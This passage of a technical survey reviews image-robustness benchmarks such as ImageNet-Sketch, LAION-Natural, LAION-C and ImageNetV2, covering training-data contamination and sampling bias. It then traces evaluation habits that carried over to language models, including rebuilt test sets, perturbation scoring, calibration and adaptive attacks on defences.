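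OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, so researchers often study LAION-400M instead, an open collection of about 400 million captioned web images that others have used to train their own versions of CLIP. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M and ImageNet's training set for near-copies of test images. They found near-copies of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M and of 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. The pattern reversed for the ordinary ImageNet validation images, with near-copies of 0.14% in LAION-400M and of 2.67% in ImageNet's training set.

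They measured how alike two images are by the cosine similarity of the vectors that a CLIP model gives them. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised 35% of the test sketches that had no close match in its training data, and up to 69% of those with a copy there. This correlation doesn't show that close matches explain CLIP's advantage, since unusual sketches may be harder for any model. To test the explanation directly, they changed the training data:

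1. They started with a version of LAION that had about 200 million images after the removal of duplicates, and added ImageNet's training images.
2. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image.
3. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that.
4. They trained a new CLIP model on what remained.

After the deletions, no test image had a closer match in the web data than in ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, which required deleting 8.3 million images, and from 72.9% to 69.5% on ImageNet-R, which required deleting 5.7 million. ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet each required fewer than 300,000 deletions, which changed accuracy on those sets by less than half a point.

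A network trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy would get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so the new CLIP model still scored 30 points above the baseline. Copies and close matches explain only a small part of that gap. But the deletions left most drawings in place. For a test sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this, and left open whether CLIP recognised sketched dogs by combining what it had learned from sketched cats and photographed dogs.

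### Training CLIP without drawings

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), written a year later by a largely overlapping team, took up that problem by trying to remove all drawings, paintings and other renditions from the training data. The team labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Pictures that keep fine surface detail count as natural, and those with flat or simplified textures count as renditions. The team trained domain classifiers on 13,000 of these images and ran them over whole training sets. The last column below counts only images that a classifier labelled with high confidence (98% precision on a validation set), so it is a lower bound.

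| Training set | Natural | Ambiguous | Rendition | Rendition, lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION, duplicates removed | 60.7% | 25.4% | 13.9% | 7.9% |
| The same, after the 2023 deletions | 63.0% | 25.2% | 11.8% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet | 89.2% | 9.6% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

The 2023 experiment had therefore removed only about a quarter of the clear renditions, and about 12 million remained.

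With the strict threshold, the team extracted 57 million natural images, which they called LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions. They trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. They also cleaned the test sets, because at least 5% of the images in several of them, including ImageNet-R, belonged to the wrong domain. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned versions of five natural test sets and seven rendition sets. The rendition sets are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five parts of DomainNet, which includes paintings, clip art and quick doodles.

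| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 57 million random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without renditions classified less than half as many renditions correctly as the model trained on a random sample, although it did slightly better on photographs. The difference was a little smaller on the uncleaned test sets, at 22.0% against 40.7%. The random sample also contained ambiguous images, such as collages, which LAION-Natural lacks. The middle row shows that these were not essential, since replacing 13 million photographs with renditions was enough to close the gap.

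Fang and colleagues had traced CLIP's robustness to its training images, but they had not established whether the diversity of those images mattered or only their resemblance to the test sets. For renditions, this experiment points strongly to resemblance. It also weakens the more optimistic reading of the 2023 results.

The finding is less certain at larger scales. The ratio between the two models' accuracies was steady for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold for larger ones. But OpenAI's CLIP trained on seven times as many images as their largest models, and those models got only about 40% of ordinary photographs right. A further experiment did show some transfer, as models that had trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

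On ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, however, the model trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as models trained on unfiltered web images, so drawings in the training data can't explain CLIP's gains there. Other kinds of domain contamination might explain them. For example, the web presumably contains many photographs of chairs lying on their sides, which would make ObjectNet's viewpoints more familiar. To test this, someone would have to define and remove the relevant photographs, but according to the 2023 study, it is unclear whether the pictures in a set like ImageNet-A form a separable domain.

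### New distortions in LAION-C

ImageNet-C has the same problem with damaged photographs, because the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six distortions that they expected to be rare even there:

- Mosaic: small pictures of matching colour replace each tile of the image
- Glitched: horizontal bands and colour channels shift out of place
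- Vertical Lines: bent vertical line segments replace the image
- Geometric Shapes: overlapping circles, squares and stars cover it
- Stickers: patches of other pictures cover parts of it
- Luminance Checkerboard: the squares of a grid alternate between lighter and darker

They applied each distortion at five intensities to 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs, sorted into 16 broad categories such as dog, boat and chair. They then tested 58 vision models on the resulting set of about 131,000 images.

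"LAION-C: An Out-of-Distribution Benchmark for Web-Scale Vision Models" reports three tests of whether LAION-C was further from web data than ImageNet-C. The first was a search of LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, which easily found similar-looking images. The second compared difficulty: scores levelled off on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C but still varied widely on LAION-C. The third used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the mean and covariance of a network's features for two collections of images. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

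The difficulty test is weak evidence, because a picture can be hard without being unfamiliar. Li and colleagues set the highest intensity so that either people or a standard vision model could only guess, and a familiar distortion would also be hard at that level. The distance is better evidence, but it compares whole collections, so it can't rule out that the web contains some images of each type. Photo mosaics and glitch art, for example, are both established genres.

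The distorted pictures retain enough information to be recognisable. Fine-tuning a large pretrained model on 336,000 distorted training pictures raised its accuracy from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers.

Nineteen people also classified the images in a darkened laboratory, for a total of 11,400 trials. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a category. The best models roughly matched the best person on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, and did far better on the other three distortions. People still did better than the models on the strongest version of Vertical Lines. The comparison somewhat favours the models, since it compares the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people and gives the people little time. Even so, the results are a large change from the late 2010s, when people easily beat models on distorted photographs.

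Models that matched people's accuracy did not make the same mistakes as people. Error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, where 0 means that two observers share no more mistakes than chance predicts and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images. Li and colleagues suspect that the models use background pixels, among other cues.

These results look more encouraging than those from LAION-Natural, but the tasks differ. LAION-C's images are all altered ImageNet photographs, and many of the models had further training on ImageNet. Parts of the original photograph also remain under the stickers and shapes, whereas a drawing contains none of the object's original texture.

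### Whether artificial distortions matter in practice

LAION-C tests models on artificial distortions, such as breaking a scene into bent vertical lines, which no camera does. Li and colleagues present it as a proxy for unexpected inputs in general. They argue that a test of unfamiliar damage now has to be artificial, because models trained on the web have probably seen every realistic kind. But someone who deploys such a model may care more about how well it handles realistic damage, familiar or not. LAION-C is useful to them only if how well a model handles one strange distortion predicts how well it handles another that might occur in practice.

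Results from the older sets give mixed support for this. In Taori and colleagues' tests, robustness to synthetic corruptions predicted robustness on ImageNet-R well but on ImageNetV2 poorly. LAION-C clearly separates models, but that doesn't show it predicts which ones will fail at a new hospital. A few of its distortions resemble everyday conditions, where objects are often partly hidden or unevenly lit. Models beat people most clearly on these distortions.

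Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, propose generating new test images for each model instead. An image generator repeatedly alters a photograph to increase the tested model's error, and stops when most of a panel of pretrained models, including CLIP, would no longer give the original label. A ResNet-50 kept 40% of its ordinary accuracy on the images made for it, and a Swin Transformer kept 67%. Because the images are new for each model, nobody can tune a model to a fixed set. But the test excludes images that most of the panel mislabels, so it can't reveal weaknesses that pretrained models share.

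### Saturation, labels and a biased sample

Contamination aside, some of the old sets are nearly saturated. The three leading models in Siméoni and colleagues' 2025 comparison were almost tied on ImageNetV2, whose 10,000 pictures are too few to rank models that close. The best score on ImageNet-A was already near its makers' estimate of how graduate students would score, although the set still separated the three models by more than four points. ImageNet-C separated them clearly, so it isn't saturated, even if its corruptions are familiar. LAION-C leaves more room to distinguish models. Across nine models pretrained on a larger LAION collection, its scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with an average of about 10 for other common sets.

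Faulty labels also matter more as scores rise. When two models get half the images wrong, a few bad labels hardly affect the comparison, but at 90% accuracy they can account for much of the remaining error. Many ImageNet pictures have more than one plausible label. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the gains from one model to the next shrank when researchers scored models against multiple labels from experts. ImageNet-C has the same problem because it repeats each validation photograph, with its label, in 75 corrupted versions. For LAION-C, Li and colleagues used broad categories and removed ambiguous photographs by hand.

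ImageNetV2's sampling was flawed. Recht and colleagues matched new Flickr pictures to ImageNet's by selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that a picture showed its class. Only about ten workers rated each picture, so the measured frequencies were rough estimates. Many of the Flickr candidates were poor examples of their class, and some got high ratings by luck. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a pile of double-headed coins and a pile of fair ones. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time, the kept coins match the double-headed ones on that measure but are still fair.

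A simplified model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution among the candidates and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet, and that n workers rate each picture. The matched set is then a mixture:

[n ÷ (n + α + β)] × ImageNet's distribution + [(α + β) ÷ (n + α + β)] × the candidates' distribution

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14, so about 29% of the new set would be no better than unfiltered candidates.

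Engstrom and colleagues then collected 40 ratings per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. In the original measurements, ImageNetV2's average had been slightly higher. Reweighting the ImageNetV2 pictures to match ImageNet's frequencies reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Correcting for the noise that remained with 40 ratings gave the estimate of 3.6 points mentioned earlier, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points.

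### Why rankings replicate, and when they may not

Models ranked in almost the same order on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, despite ImageNetV2's biased sampling. Moritz Hardt draws on cases like this to argue that rankings carry over between datasets but absolute scores do not. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls model rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

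*What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, by Shirali and Hardt, shows how a detail of a dataset's construction can change absolute scores. Models trained on ImageNet did much worse on LAIONet, a version of ImageNet assembled by searching LAION's captions. Shirali and Hardt attribute the drop to how the images were selected. ImageNet's makers filtered pictures by looking at them, which favoured stereotypical examples, while searching only the captions leaves more variety. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the models' ranking still remained stable. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024), which used the deliberately dissimilar dataset mentioned earlier, found that the ranking was unchanged and that the size of each architecture's improvement over its predecessors was strongly correlated across the two datasets.

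In the ImageNot experiment, every architecture learned from the same training images, whereas developers of web-trained models each use their own data and often keep it secret. Hardt compares the result to an exam in which a weaker student beats a stronger one by preparing better. If one company's web data happens to contain more sketches than another's, its model may win on ImageNet-Sketch without being better at handling unfamiliar pictures.

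The 2023 contamination study lists two CLIP models with the same network design and about 400 million training images each, one trained by OpenAI on its private data and the other trained on LAION-400M.

| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's | 63.4% | 42.3% | 69.2% | 31.4% |
| LAION-400M | 62.9% | 49.4% | 73.5% | 21.6% |

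The models are nearly equal on ImageNet, but the LAION model is seven points better on sketches and the OpenAI model is ten points better on ImageNet-A, so neither is more robust overall. The models have the same design and were trained on almost the same amount of data, so these differences most likely come from the contents of the training sets.

Hardt's remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task-specific examples before testing it, so that all are equally prepared. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) applied this idea to language models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They stress that training on material like the test distorts comparisons, though it is not cheating. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, newer models seemed to score higher than older ones for the same amount of computing. After fine-tuning all the models on the same examples,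 they found that both groups followed the same curve.

This remedy depends on having suitable examples. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that different training sets for reasoning can give the same model substantially different results. MMLU's official training examples focus on reading comprehension, while its test covers general knowledge.

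Fine-tuning every model on drawings would make a comparison on ImageNet-R fairer, but it would also make drawings familiar to all of them, and the test is meant to show how models handle unfamiliar kinds of images. Fine-tuning on ImageNet's photographs removes much of the effective robustness that the test should detect, as Radford and colleagues found with CLIP. Training each model from scratch on controlled data, as in the ImageNot and LAION-Natural experiments, avoids both problems, but it is expensive and can't be used to judge a model that a company has already trained on secret data.

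### Robustness scores and general capability

When models rank the same way on ImageNet and on a robustness set, Hardt can count this as evidence for ImageNet, but it is also a reason to doubt that the robustness set adds anything. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raise the same doubt about AI safety benchmarks in general. The title is their term for presenting improvements in general capability as progress on safety, which is easy to do if a safety benchmark mostly measures capability.

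For image models, Ren and colleagues used ImageNet accuracy as the measure of capability in *Safetywashing* and calculated its Spearman correlation with other scores. This statistic compares two rankings and runs from −100% to 100%. The correlation was 97.9% for ImageNet-A and −41.8% for accuracy under projected gradient descent, a standard adversarial attack. They conclude that ImageNet-A may have measured something distinct in earlier models, but that scores on it are now largely indistinguishable from general performance. Hendrycks co-wrote *Safetywashing* and co-created ImageNet-A, so he is partly criticising his own dataset.

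The 97.9% figure comes from 63 models, all adversarially trained. The relationship can be much weaker among models with different training data, as the ten-point difference between the two CLIP models on ImageNet-A shows. The study also didn't test ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R, so it doesn't establish that robustness scores in general track capability.

Ren and colleagues also criticise how researchers used the corruption benchmarks. Early work proposed metrics that controlled for general capability, but later papers increasingly used metrics that did not. Relative mCE controls for capability by subtracting each network's clean error. The mCE figures for DINOv3 and its rivals lack this correction, so part of their improvement over older networks reflects fewer mistakes on clean photographs. Ren and colleagues doubt that good norms can survive once a score becomes popular, and recommend benchmarks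 designed to separate safety from capability.

### Reading an old score today

The old sets can still test generalisation when researchers control the training data. A model trained on LAION-Natural has seen almost no drawings, so its score on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch measures much the same thing as an ImageNet classifier's score did in 2020. The sets are therefore useful for comparing architectures or training methods, provided every model is trained on the same images.

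For a model trained on unfiltered web data, a high score on ImageNet-R is evidence that it recognises renditions, however it learned to. That is enough for a museum that wants to label its paintings. But the score is poor evidence that the model would cope with a kind of image that is rare on the web, such as scans from a new medical instrument.

Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones, because contamination usually raises a score. CLIP's ResNet-50 recognised only about a third of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, even though its training data probably included many sketches. Exposure to sketches can't explain the low score, although bad labels or awkward class names might account for some of the errors.

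Domain contamination matters least for ImageNetV2 because its images were meant to be the same kind as ImageNet's. ImageNetV2 can still show whether a model has overfit to the original validation images, but it never tested how models handle unfamiliar kinds of images.

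## Measurement habits that passed to the testing of language models

People who test language models use several procedures that robustness researchers had already applied to image classifiers. The resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing, since language researchers could have devised them independently or taken them from statistics. Citations, shared authors and explicit acknowledgements are better evidence, and they show a clear link for rebuilt test sets, a partial one for perturbed inputs and almost none for calibration, which meteorologists and statisticians had studied decades earlier. Researchers also tailor attacks to the specific defence they are testing, a practice that some of its developers brought from image classifiers to language models.

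### Rebuilding a test set to detect overfitting

Evaluators check whether a model has overfit to a test by writing new questions that closely match the old ones and comparing the model's accuracy on the two sets. A model that has memorised the old questions should do worse on the new ones. Language models need this check more than ImageNet classifiers did, because web text often contains the tests. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched DCLM-baseline, a large collection of training text, for questions from widely used benchmarks. It flagged as contaminated 27.7% of MMLU entries and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

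The best-known rebuilt test for language models is GSM1k. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, modelled it on GSM8k, a collection of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. They worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and used only human writers:

1. Annotators looked at three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that took a specified number of steps to solve. The mix of step counts followed GSM8k's.
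2. Reviewers checked each problem, and other annotators solved it without seeing the intended solution. If the two answers differed, the team discarded the problem. This left 1,419 of the original 2,108.
3. A separate team audited the rest and passed 1,375.
4. Zhang and colleagues removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched GSM8k's as closely as possible, which left 1,205.

They then checked the match in three ways. Annotators who saw four GSM8k problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set was no harder. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, when GSM8k was released, also did about equally well on both sets.

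The largest drop in accuracy from GSM8k to GSM1k was 8%. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size and version, while leading models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini showed little or no drop. Models with similar GSM8k scores had quite different drops, which the difficulty of the problems can't easily explain. This makes the result more informative than the one on ImageNetV2, where all models had similar drops that a difference between the pictures can explain.

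Memorisation seems to be only part of the cause. Models usually assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on, so Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to GSM8k's test problems. That probability had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the drop in accuracy. But one of the most overfit models assigned the problems a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models assigned them a high one yet had almost no drop. A developer can also overfit by collecting training problems that resemble the benchmark, or by using benchmark scores to choose which version of a model to release. An overfit model may still be able to do arithmetic; Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but solved more than half of the new problems.

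Zhang and colleagues call the ImageNetV2 study "a major inspiration" and thank Dan Hendrycks for comments. They made one important change by keeping the new questions private. They promised to release them by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. The data is now on Scale AI's *gsm1k* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Developers can now train on GSM1k too, so a high score is weaker evidence for newer models.

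*Measuring what Matters* (2025) also presents the habit as formal advice, recommending that benchmark makers keep some questions hidden and test for contamination. It warns that a field can overfit to a popular benchmark even when developers act in good faith, because they keep the techniques that happen to score well on it.

Altering an old test takes less work than writing a new one. MaxxBench, which Lo and Lo introduced in 2026, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and updates the solutions and tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a replication with two recent Chinese models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are larger than any on GSM1k, but they are similar for both models, as on ImageNetV2. They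 show overfitting only to the extent that the altered tasks are no harder than the originals. GSM1k used human solvers to check this for its own problems.

The same paper presents more direct evidence of contamination. It gave four base models (models that have only been pretrained) a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they answered. Some then reproduced other questions from the same test, with the reference answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of GSM8k this way and 96.3% of HumanEval, a programming test. When every reproduced question was marked wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four. This adjusted score is best read as a lower bound, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised, as the GSM1k results suggest.

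### Perturbing inputs and reporting the worst result

A perturbation test changes a question slightly without changing its correct answer, for example by adding typos. It guards against giving a model credit for questions that it gets right in only one wording. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, or HELM, applied such tests to 30 models from 12 organisations in 2022. For each question, HELM counts the worst result over all the altered versions:

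robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σᵢ minₜ correct(t(xᵢ))

Here n is the number of questions, xᵢ is a question, t is one of the alterations, and "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model answers ten questions, each in three versions, and gets a different two questions wrong in each version. Its average accuracy is 80%, but its robust accuracy is 40%, because it got six of the ten questions wrong at least once.

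HELM applies the worst-case scoring of adversarial robustness to ordinary damage of the kind that ImageNet-C imitates, whereas ImageNet-C averages over its corruptions. A model's worst-case score can be far below its ordinary accuracy. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters, had the third-highest accuracy on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, at 72.6%. Its accuracy fell to 38.9% under perturbation.

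HELM also reports results separately for different groups of people where the data allows, much as WILDS scored satellite models on their worst region. In a test of toxic comment detection, Meta's OPT model scored 51.3% on comments that mentioned Black people and 50.8% on comments that mentioned White people. When the comments were perturbed, these scores fell to 8.8% and 24.3%. Neither plain accuracy nor a single robust score would have shown this difference. But OPT's original scores were close to chance, so the drops probably reflect unstable guesses more than lost ability.

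The evidence that these habits came from computer vision is mixed. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) cites the WILDS paper and work on adversarial images in its account of robustness, but not ImageNet-C. Its author list includes Percy Liang, who had also worked on WILDS, and Shibani Santurkar and Dimitris Tsipras, who had helped write Engstrom and colleagues' correction of ImageNetV2. But language researchers also had their own tradition of robustness testing. HELM cites papers from 2017 and 2018 on misleading or noisy text, and it took much of its perturbation code from NL-Augmenter, a tool for altering text. The vision work influenced HELM, but language researchers would probably have tested models on typos without it.

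By 2023 some of the language tests needed replacing. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) collected pairs of training and test sets from 177 language-processing papers and fine-tuned 19 models on them. On 14 of the pairs with an out-of-distribution test set, at least one model scored over 90% on ordinary test data and lost no more than 3% on the out-of-distribution data. Gupta and colleagues concluded that further work on those pairs was unlikely to reveal much about robustness.

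They cite Taori and colleagues for the idea that a small gap between the two scores suggests robustness. But they compare the scores directly, without the baseline that effective robustness requires, so an easy test set could make a model look robust.

Other procedures still exposed failures. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced CheckList in 2020, a set of many simple tests of particular skills, such as handling negation. Models that decide whether two questions mean the same thing all scored above 89% on the standard test, but one scored only 51% on CheckList. Gupta and colleagues also used contrast sets, groups of nearly identical examples with different correct answers, and counted a model as consistent only if it got a whole group right. The consistency of Flan-T5-11B, a Google model, was much lower than its accuracy on the original examples. Larger models did better on CheckList, but the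 gains levelled off. The largest model Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned had about 13 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

Perturbation tests have since spread to AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks with three kinds of change. They reworded instructions ("cancel my subscription" became "end my plan"), altered the software environment, for example by reordering the fields in a database reply, and made tools fail. Each robustness score is

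R = min(accuracy with the change ÷ accuracy without it, 1)

so an agent that falls from 60% to 48% scores 0.8. This ratio would miss the problem in the ten-question example above. The model there gets 80% in every version, so its ratio is 1, even though rewording changes which questions it gets right. Rabanser and colleagues do measure a related kind of instability separately, by repeating identical tasks. A task on which the agent succeeds in a share p of its runs scores (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

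Rabanser and colleagues name HELM as an inspiration, and any influence from vision research came through it. Vision research is at most a distant source, because they took their main categories from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous. The September 2026 survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adopts their categories and includes performance under paraphrases among the standard questions to ask about a system.

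Researchers also use perturbation tests in medical imaging, where a hospital's scanner or tissue stain can change how a slide looks. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested 12 pathology foundation models on 11 kinds of change. For each image, they searched for the alteration within a given limit that most increased the model's error. They then averaged the model's AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect, over a range of limits. Most models scored about 0.8 to 1.0 under changes such as blur and rotation, and 0.6 to 0.75 under changes in staining. Under noise, brightness changes and compression, they scored only 0.4 to 0.6, roughly the same as guessing.

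Yajnik and colleagues also sorted similar images into clusters and kept each cluster entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. This lowered average AUC by 0.02 on one dataset and 0.23 on another, compared with a random split. Both procedures resemble earlier robustness work, but there is no documented evidence that they came from the vision benchmarks. The paper's reference list includes neither ImageNet-C nor WILDS, and the search comes from a pathology toolbox that two of the three authors helped write in 2022.

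### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues' *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, it should rain on 70% of the days when a calibrated model predicts a 70% chance of rain. Without calibration, people can't tell when to trust a model or overrule it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* raised this concern about speech recognisers that are confident even when wrong.

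The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Evaluators sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The table shows an invented example with 100 answers.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
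| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 50 | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |
| Middle | 30 | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| Low | 20 | 40% | 45% | 5 points | 1.0 |

The ECE is 11.5 points, mostly because the model is overconfident in its most confident answers.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. The model in the table got 67 of its 100 answers right. If it had reported 67% confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero, but nobody could have used its confidence to find the mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also use the Brier score, the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. If every answer in the table has its bin's average confidence, the Brier score is 0.216, slightly better than the 0.221 for constant confidence. (They subtract the score from 1 so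 that higher numbers mean better reliability.)

HELM measured calibration with expected calibration error (ECE), using ten bins. It also measured accuracy on the tenth of answers in which a model was most confident, since some models can assign lower confidence to harder questions even when their probabilities are wrong. The relationship between accuracy and calibration varied across datasets. More accurate models were better calibrated on the science questions of OpenBookQA but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

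Calibration originated outside robustness research. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) traces it to papers from 1973 and 1983, and cites a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues, who applied it to modern neural networks. Robustness researchers helped keep it on the safety agenda and stressed the harder problem of calibration on data unlike the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues called this the greater challenge in 2021, and proposed teaching models to attach calibrated confidence to free-form answers. But HELM could have taken the basic measure directly from statistics.

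### Testing a defence against attacks designed for it

Robustness researchers learned to distrust defences that had been tested only against standard attacks. Many attacks on image classifiers use gradients, which show how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. A defence can make the gradients uninformative, for example by adding randomness, without correcting the classifier's weaknesses. The standard attack then fails, and the defence looks better than it is. In an adaptive evaluation, the tester studies the defence and designs an attack specifically for it.

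*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) made this problem widely known by showing that several published defences had relied on uninformative gradients. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found that many newer defences still failed under adaptive attacks, even though their inventors had often tried to test them with such attacks.

Adaptive evaluation takes expert time, and its results are hard to compare because each defence faces a different attack. AutoAttack, also from 2020, partly solves this by running the same four attacks in the same way on every model. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built a public leaderboard, *RobustBench*, around it. In their demonstration on 50 small images, one defended model classified 92% correctly without an attack, 58% under an ordinary gradient attack and 52% under only two of AutoAttack's four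 attacks.

RobustBench generally accepts only defences that a fixed set of attacks is likely to test reliably. A defence must have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation procedure while classifying. Croce and colleagues also welcome adaptive evaluations from outsiders and aim to report the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model. On CIFAR-10, the standard set of very small images, a defence from 2019 has 59.5% accuracy under attack. The leading entry, from 2024, has 73.7%, still well below its 93.7% on unaltered images. The improvement is more likely to be real because both defences were tested to the same standard.

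RobustBench also ranks models on ImageNet-C. In May 2022, Croce and colleagues added a set of more realistic corruptions but continued to order the leaderboard by ImageNet-C scores. They added the new set partly to check whether models had overfit to the original corruptions, the same reasoning that led to ImageNetV2.

In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported that most of the language-model defences they examined had looked strong in their original tests but failed against adaptive attacks. Nicholas Carlini also co-wrote both of the earlier papers on image classifiers, so the habit of testing defences with adaptive attacks passed to language models partly through him. The principle is older, since cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a system works.

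Broad evaluations of language models often leave out adversarial attacks. HELM excluded them because they would have required too many queries to each model, and Rabanser and colleagues excluded them from their study of agents. A good robustness score from either is therefore little evidence of how a system handles deliberate attacks. Gupta and colleagues found that published results in earlier language research had exaggerated how often attacks succeeded. Success is harder to define for text than for images, because changing a single word can alter what a sentence means, while tiny changes to pixels leave a picture looking the same.

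### Habits that evaluators dropped

In December 2023, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) replaced the original HELM benchmark with *HELM Lite*, which was cheaper and measured only capabilities. They dropped the perturbations because robustness scores had correlated strongly with accuracy, and calibration because many newer models did not provide the probabilities behind their answers.

The correlation is a reasonable argument for leaving perturbations out of a ranking, but a weak one for not measuring robustness at all. The same data include TNLG v2's drop on NarrativeQA, and such cases are easy to miss when the overall correlation is strong. Effective robustness addressed this problem in vision by subtracting the score expected from a model's accuracy, but neither HELM's worst-case score nor Rabanser and colleagues' ratio does this.

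Rabanser and colleagues found in 2026 that agents had become much more capable but only slightly more reliable. This suggests that measuring agents' accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring their reliability. But they said consistency and predictability needed the most work, not robustness to perturbations, so Liang and colleagues may have been right that simple perturbations added little.

Calibration testing returned in a form that doesn't require a model's internal probabilities, which companies can still withhold. An evaluator can instead ask the model to state its confidence, and Rabanser and colleagues' measures work with confidence stated this way. According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained HELM since June 2026, and its leaderboards will receive no new evaluations.

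## Robustness methods that survived by changing purpose

Hendrycks and Woodside's claim that training techniques tend to disappear in an upheaval has some counterexamples. Developers of language models have used test-time training, group DRO, weight averaging and adversarial training, all of which robustness researchers had worked on for image classifiers. How much these cases count against the claim depends on how much of each method survived and whether language researchers got it from robustness research.

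### Test-time training

A network normally stops learning before it is used. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) instead trained the network briefly on each test picture before classifying that picture. Test pictures have no labels, so they added a second task that doesn't need them, in which the network predicts whether a picture has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The two tasks share the network's early layers.

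1. During training, the network learns to classify objects and predict rotations at the same time.
2. At test time, it takes ten small training steps on the rotation task, using altered copies of the one test picture. Only the shared layers change.
3. The updated network classifies the picture.
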